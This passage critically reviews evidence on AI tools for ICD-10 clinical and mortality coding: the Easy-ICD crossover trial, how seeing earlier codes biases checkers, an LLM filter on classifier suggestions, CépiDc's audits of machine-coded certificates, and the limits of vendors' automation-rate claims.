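Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia*, tested their program, Easy-ICD, in a crossover randomized trial, in which every participant works both with and without the tool. Easy-ICD reads a discharge note and suggests five to seven ICD-10 codes. The coder can choose one or more of them, or none.

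The researchers invited more than 100 coders, of whom 17 enrolled and 15 provided usable data. Seven were Norwegian and eight Swedish, and 11 had over five years' experience. Each coded the same 20 Swedish notes, starting with the ten longest. The table gives the median time per note and the accuracy measured against codes from one senior coder:

| Notes | Group 1 (nine people) | Group 2 (six people) |
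|---|---|---|
| Ten long notes | Without tool: 270 seconds, 62% | With tool: 121.5 seconds, 67% |
| Ten short notes | With tool: 119 seconds, 70% | Without tool: 101.5 seconds, 60% |

In the paper, the tool reduced time on long notes by an estimated 123 seconds, or 46 percent. It made no significant difference to time on short notes. Accuracy was higher with the tool on both types of note, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

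The time saving is less certain than it looks. Each person coded the long notes only once, so the comparison is between two small groups of people. The researchers assigned people to the groups alternately instead of at random, and Group 2 may just have been faster coders. They were also slightly faster on the short notes, which they coded without the tool. The analysis understates the uncertainty because it treats all 150 timings of long notes as independent, although they came from 15 people.

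Coders in the trial don't seem to have accepted many wrong suggestions. Their precision on long notes was 90 percent with or without the tool, and on short notes it rose from 90 percent without the tool to 100 percent with it. But they still missed about three in ten of the reference codes when they had the tool's suggestions.

The test was also fairly easy, because Easy-ICD covers only diseases of the digestive system. The researchers logged which suggestions people accepted but don't report how people did when the list lacked the right code, which would be the best test of over-reliance.

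Chomutare and colleagues cite a Taiwanese study in which a coding tool raised coders' median F1 from 0.83 to 0.92 but saved them almost no time. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics planned its experiment, it treated the effect of suggestions on its own coders as an open question.

Older evidence from death certificates suggests that seeing someone else's codes makes a checker more lenient. In Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, several people checked the same coders' work:

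| Who checked | Earlier codes visible | Error rate found |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | None | 4.27% |
| Ordinary coder | The original coder's | 3.67% |
| Expert | The original coder's and one other's | 3.05% |

The expert who saw the earlier codes found nearly 30 percent fewer errors than the one who didn't. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since a certificate can have more than one defensible code. But the ordinary coders knew that someone would review their checks, so they were probably more careful than usual. The earlier codes came from people, and coders may trust a machine more or less than they trust a colleague.

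French coders partly avoid this problem by accident. For technical reasons, they can see the underlying cause the network predicted but not its codes for the other conditions, so they largely have to recode a certificate to check it.

### Leaving the missing codes to the coder

Some researchers judge suggested codes only by precision because they assume a human coder will add any that are missing. In *Integrating Agentic AI to Automate ICD-10 Medical Coding* (2025), Akkhawatthanakun, Narupiyakul and colleagues used the classifier PLM-ICD to suggest 15 codes for each of 19,801 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. A language model then removed the codes it classified as unsupported.

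With the small model Llama 3.2 3B as the filter, wrong suggestions fell by 73 percent. But precision went from 55.8 to 55.1 percent, so the filter must have removed right codes about as often as wrong ones. PLM-ICD's 15 suggestions included about eight right codes and seven wrong ones, and about two of each remained after filtering.

A coder would therefore have to find six codes that the classifier had already found. No coders took part in the study, and coders in the Scandinavian trial missed many codes even when they had a list. A shorter list is quicker to check, but it helps only if the filter removes mostly wrong codes or the coder still reads the whole record.

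### Finding confident errors

Boulet and colleagues' simulation shows why accepted cases need checking too. After coders had reviewed their share, the network's underlying cause still differed from the coder's on roughly 13 percent of the certificates left to it. Most of these certificates had not been sent for review because the network's confidence was high enough.

NCHS checked human coders' work for such errors long before it used machine learning. In the 1970s, one person coded a batch of 2,000 to 4,000 certificates, and two others independently coded 10 percent of it. If the first coder's error rate on that sample was above 5 percent, a fourth person recoded the whole batch. A hospital could check a machine's accepted codes in the same way.

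Auditors also need to decide which errors matter. Harris and French found an error rate of 4.27 percent when they counted every condition on the death certificate, but 2.21 percent when they counted only the underlying cause, because many wrong codes did not affect which cause was recorded as underlying.

A random sample can estimate the error rate but may miss a rare, repeated mistake. If 2 percent of accepted codes are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about six errors. Finding exactly six would suggest a true rate between about 0.7 and 4.3 percent. But if an outdated rule affects one accepted code in 1,000, the same sample has only a 26 percent chance of including an example.

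Targeted checks can find these mistakes. CépiDc's rule-based software can take the French word "sur" ("on") to mean that one condition caused another. For 2023, coders reviewed 936 certificates where this reading looked doubtful and changed the underlying cause on 89 percent of them.

Across all such checks, coders reviewed about 8,400 certificates and changed the underlying cause on 32 percent. They changed it on 39 percent of the certificates coded by the rules, 32 percent of those coded by the network and 22 percent of those coded by people. CépiDc picked these certificates because they looked suspicious or concerned sensitive deaths, so these are not general error rates.

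CépiDc also has people code a random sample (about 47,000 for 2023) of the certificates that the rules reject. Many of these go into the network's training data, but certificates that the network coded do not. If coders saw only the low-confidence cases, the network would get no new human corrections on the kinds of certificate that it codes wrongly with high confidence.

### Commercial autonomous coding

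Some companies sell "autonomous coding", in which software sends codes for billing without human review. An automation rate measures coverage. A rate of 90 percent means that no person reviews 90 percent of the cases, but it doesn't measure how many of those cases are coded correctly.

The automation rate also depends on what the vendor counts. If a system codes 90 percent of visits in departments that handle half of a hospital's visits, it codes only 45 percent of the hospital's visits. Accuracy figures can also be inflated if they come from coders who saw the software's answers before judging them.

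The studies of ProFees and ProCode, the two commercial systems discussed earlier, do not settle the question because neither was an independent audit of codes that had gone to insurers without review. Such an audit would have coders code a random sample of the accepted visits without seeing the software's answers, and would report the error rate alongside the automation rate.
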